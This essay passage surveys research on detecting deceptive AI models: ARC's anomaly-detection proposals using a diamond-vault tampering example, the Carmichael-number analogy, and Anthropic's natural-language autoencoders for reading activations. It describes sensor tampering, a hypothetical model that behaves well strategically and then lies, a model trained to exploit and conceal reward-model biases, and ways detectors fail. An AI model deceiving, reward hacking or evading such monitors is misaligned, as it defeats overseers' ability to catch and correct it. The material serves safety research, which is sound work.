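Using several detectors may not help much either. Across tasks and layers, the results of the sparse-autoencoder count correlated at 0.99 with those of the Mahalanobis distance. Most activation-based detectors seem to draw the same distinctions, so they also tend to fail together. Detectors based on the estimated effects were more independent and sometimes did slightly better than chance where the others had failed, but a simple combination of the two kinds did not improve results.

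It's also unclear what the successful detectors responded to. On Llama, the Mahalanobis detector did slightly better when Alice and Bob would give the same answer (0.750) than when they would give different ones (0.712). That could be the alarm ARC wants, one that goes off when the model reaches a right answer in the wrong way. But the model must somehow represent which group a name belongs to, and the detector may have responded to that instead of to the faulty reasoning.

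None of these models was trying to avoid detection. ARC suggests a harder test, in which a defender must commit to a detection method before an attacker trains a model to misbehave on a secret trigger. ARC would count reliable wins by the defender as meaningful evidence that people can tell different mechanisms apart. Johnston and colleagues think the current methods may be good enough for low-stakes uses, such as picking out cases for further investigation, but not for high-stakes ones.

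### Harmless behaviour can be new too

Suppose that nobody tried to steal the diamond in any of the trusted examples. The AI system then proposes a new lock, and the model predicts that it will stop a thief. The diamond stays on camera for a reason that was absent from the trusted examples. ARC concedes that a detector could flag the lock as readily as it flags tampering, and describes this as anomaly detection working too well.

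The quirky models show how easily this kind of novelty arises. More than 99 per cent of the easy science questions had the answer "true", and more than 99 per cent of the hard ones had the answer "false", a more extreme shift than Johnston and colleagues had intended. An honest answer to a hard question could therefore look quite unlike the trusted cases.

AUROC doesn't fully reveal this problem. Suppose the trusted cases have squared distances of around 2, harmless new cases around 20 and harmful ones around 25. A detector could rank every harmful case above every harmless one and have an AUROC of 1. But with a threshold of 9.2, chosen from the trusted cases, it would flag every new case.

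ARC replies that an AI system using only familiar ways of protecting the diamond could still find plans that no person could have thought of. It adds that, for some purposes, it may be acceptable to flag everything new and have people examine it. That works only if the people can tell a good lock from a trick and there are few enough alarms for them to examine each one properly.

The reply that ARC considers most important uses a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. If the lock works, the camera and the plate both give normal readings because the diamond is safe, just as they did when nobody tried to steal it. If a thief tampers with both sensors, the readings still look normal, but for a different reason. A detector could accept a new event as long as it affects the two sensors through the usual cause, which is that the diamond is safe. This would allow new locks without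 allowing tampering. ARC thought the approach looked plausible for simple kinds of explanation, but had mostly set it aside until it knew more about how explanations would work.

### Tampering can be part of what is normal

A detector learns what is normal from trusted training cases, so it may learn to accept any deception among them. To allow for a small amount of deception, ARC proposes that the overseer choose a number ε larger than the total share of bad reasons in the training cases. She doesn't need to know which reasons are bad. The detector raises an alarm if it can leave out the reason behind a new output and still account for at least 1 − ε of the training cases, because that reason might be a bad one.

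Suppose the diamond appears on camera for four reasons, and ε is 1 per cent.

| Why the diamond appears on camera | Share of training cases | Share explained without this reason | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 90% | 10% | No |
| Guards stop a thief | 9% | 91% | No |
| A siren scares a thief away | 0.6% | 99.4% | Yes |
| A thief tampers with the cameras | 0.4% | 99.6% | Yes |

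The method flags the tampering, but it also flags the siren, which is harmless and just as rare. If tampering made up 2 per cent of the training cases, the remaining reasons would explain only 98 per cent, and the method would raise no alarm. The overseer therefore needs a reliable upper limit on how often the model was already deceiving people in training. In a real network, the reasons also won't be separate items whose shares add up.

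ARC hopes that the same approach can catch a model that has behaved well only for strategic reasons. In its example, a model that secretly wants to produce paperclips predicts videos accurately in training because it has concluded that this is how it will survive. Once deployed, it gives false predictions to help a robot rebellion. A detector would treat the model's strategic thinking as normal, because it was also present in training. But ARC hopes a detector could notice that the model's answers have switched from depending on its beliefs about the videos to depending on what helps the rebellion.

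The alarm would catch the model when it changes its behaviour, but not before. The developer could then shut the model down and retrain it on the case that set off the alarm. ARC concedes that this may not be enough when the stakes are high, because even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe. If the model had already told successful lies of the same kind in training, there might be no change to notice.

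### Two reasons that no fast test can separate

Finding the explanation may take too much computation. ARC says there is a good chance that it won't be possible, but gives three reasons for continuing. First, there are plausible methods, such as learning features and working backwards from the model's output. Second, in the examples where these methods fail, training a detector would probably fail even with correct labels, so the difficulty isn't specific to ARC's approach. Third, if this were the only obstacle left, ARC would have turned a vague problem about what models know into a purely algorithmic one, which would be progress for researchers but wouldn't yet give an overseer an alarm.

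Even with an explanation, it may be impossible to tell two reasons apart quickly. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates this with Fermat's test for prime numbers. To test a number n, you pick a smaller number a, raise it to the power n and divide by n. If the remainder is a, n passes. Every prime passes for every a, and most other numbers fail after a few choices of a.

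A few numbers that aren't prime, called Carmichael numbers, also pass for every a. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because, by coincidence, 560 is divisible by 2, 10 and 16, each of which is one less than a prime factor of 561. Primes pass for a different reason, which is that they have no smaller factors. Someone who knew only Fermat's test would see the same result for both. If she asked an AI system for a number that passes and also has some property that is rare among primes, she might well get a Carmichael number. Similarly, an owner who asks for a plan that keeps the diamond on camera may get one that tampers with the cameras.

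Mathematicians have better tests for primes. One of them checks the intermediate steps of the calculation. Dividing 2²⁸⁰ by 561 leaves remainder 1, but dividing its square root, 2¹⁴⁰, by 561 leaves remainder 67. If 561 were prime, any number whose square leaves remainder 1 would itself leave remainder 1 or 560, so 561 isn't prime.

ARC worries that training could produce a model that relies on something like Fermat's test, without giving anyone a way to find the better test. Mathematicians were in this position until the 1970s. ARC knows of no clear example of two distinct mechanisms that lead to the same output and that no fast test can separate. Even so, a general theorem that distinct mechanisms can always be told apart would have to be strong enough to rule out undetected tampering, and ARC thinks there is only about a 20 per cent chance that such a theorem is true.

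If no fast test exists, interpreting the network in human terms can't supply one either. The owner would have to make tampering harder than protecting the diamond, for example by installing many different sensors and having other AI systems look for weaknesses in them. ARC finds this unattractive as a long-term solution because the most capable systems might still tamper with the sensors whenever they could, and only better defences would stop them.

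### Translating activations into text

An alarm would be easier to investigate if it came with a description of what the model was processing. Anthropic's interpretability team had long tried to break networks down into components that people can understand, aiming eventually to explain the whole mechanism. In December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced that the team was now focusing on work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason was that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Another was that investigators need to find out what a model was "thinking" when it did something wrong. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

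Lindsey writes that as models put less of their reasoning into words, it becomes more urgent to improve, test and use monitors that inspect their activations directly.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to inspect activations by translating them into text, using two copies of the model under study. The first copy receives the activations for one token and writes a description in ordinary language. The second copy reconstructs the activations from that description alone. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close to the original. After training, the reconstructions account for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations.

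This reward doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the reconstructions kept improving. The researchers now first train both copies on summaries that Claude wrote, which has kept the text readable so far. They also checked for a hidden code by rewording the descriptions or translating them into French. The second copy could still rebuild the activations almost as well, so most of the information seems to be in the words' ordinary meaning.

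The translations helped researchers diagnose a fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian. They showed that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker well before it began its answer. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. A Mahalanobis alarm might have flagged the same conversations, but it wouldn't have helped the researchers find the cause.

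However, the translations often contain false statements. When the model read a text about Korean historical records, one translation named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Statements about the general theme are more reliable than statements about details, and a statement that recurs over several neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues established this by comparing the translations with the text the model was reading, but there is no similar text to check statements about what the model believes or intends.

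The researchers therefore looked for indirect evidence. They translated the activations at 50 random points in each conversation and counted the conversation if any translation suggested that the model thought it was being tested. They counted only 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing tests. On 10 of 16 actual evaluations, they counted more than 5 per cent of conversations, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested in its own words. When they made prompts more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same on all 11 evaluations they tried. This is good evidence that the translations respond to what the model suspects, but not that the rates are accurate. On a test involving blackmail, the translations revealed suspicion less often than the model's own words did, apparently because the 50 points usually missed the relevant passage.

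The researchers also had AI agents investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit known biases in the reward model, the system that scores answers during training, and to conceal this. One of those biases favoured recipes with chocolate. Agents with access to the translations could discover the hidden motive without seeing the training data. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. They had a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none that connected the separate habits to the reward model. The translations also depended on which layer the researchers translated. Those from a later layer mentioned particular biases but not the reward model.

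Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that the results of tools like sparse autoencoders "don't speak for themselves". Translations are much easier to use, but that also makes them easier to believe when they are wrong. Unlike an unnamed feature, which offers no explanation, a translation can give an investigator a fluent but false one. She should treat the translation as a suggestion and test it another way, as the researchers did when they searched the training data for the cause of the Russian answers.

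### Why a view inside may not settle deployment

Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *The Open-Box Fallacy*, accept that knowing how a model works is useful, but deny that it should decide whether anyone may use the model. They compare approving a model to licensing a surgeon. A hospital relies on exams, supervised practice, records of her results, liability, and the power to withdraw her licence, and doesn't need a theory of how her brain reaches each decision.

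One proposal would authorize each use of an AI system separately, because a model can be good at one task and bad at another that looks similar. Each use would need a defined scope, outputs that someone independent can check, monitoring after release, a responsible organization, a way for affected people to appeal, and a procedure for withdrawing permission. Meeting one condition well couldn't make up for completely failing another. According to the proposal, only 62 of 692 AI medical devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration had a forward-looking study of how they performed after release.

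An overseer can apply this to unnamed features too. Someone has to decide in advance who investigates an alarm, how quickly, and who may stop the system.

The comparison with surgeons is weaker where a model may be deceiving people. Hospitals find out about bad surgeons because someone notices that their patients get worse. In the vault, the owner relies on cameras to detect theft, and the thief has tampered with them. Monitoring the results would show no thefts until someone opened the vault.

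Konrad and colleagues agree that looking inside a model is probably the most direct way to detect deceptive aims, and necessary where no other signal is reliable. But they cite a clinical study that found a 53-point gap between how well researchers could detect a hazard in a model's internal activity and how well the model's answers reflected it. They conclude that understanding a model doesn't guarantee control over it. This is a strong reason not to expect knowledge of a model's internals to fix its behaviour, but a weaker objection to using an internal signal as an alarm, because the vault's owner can send someone to check on the diamond without first correcting the model.
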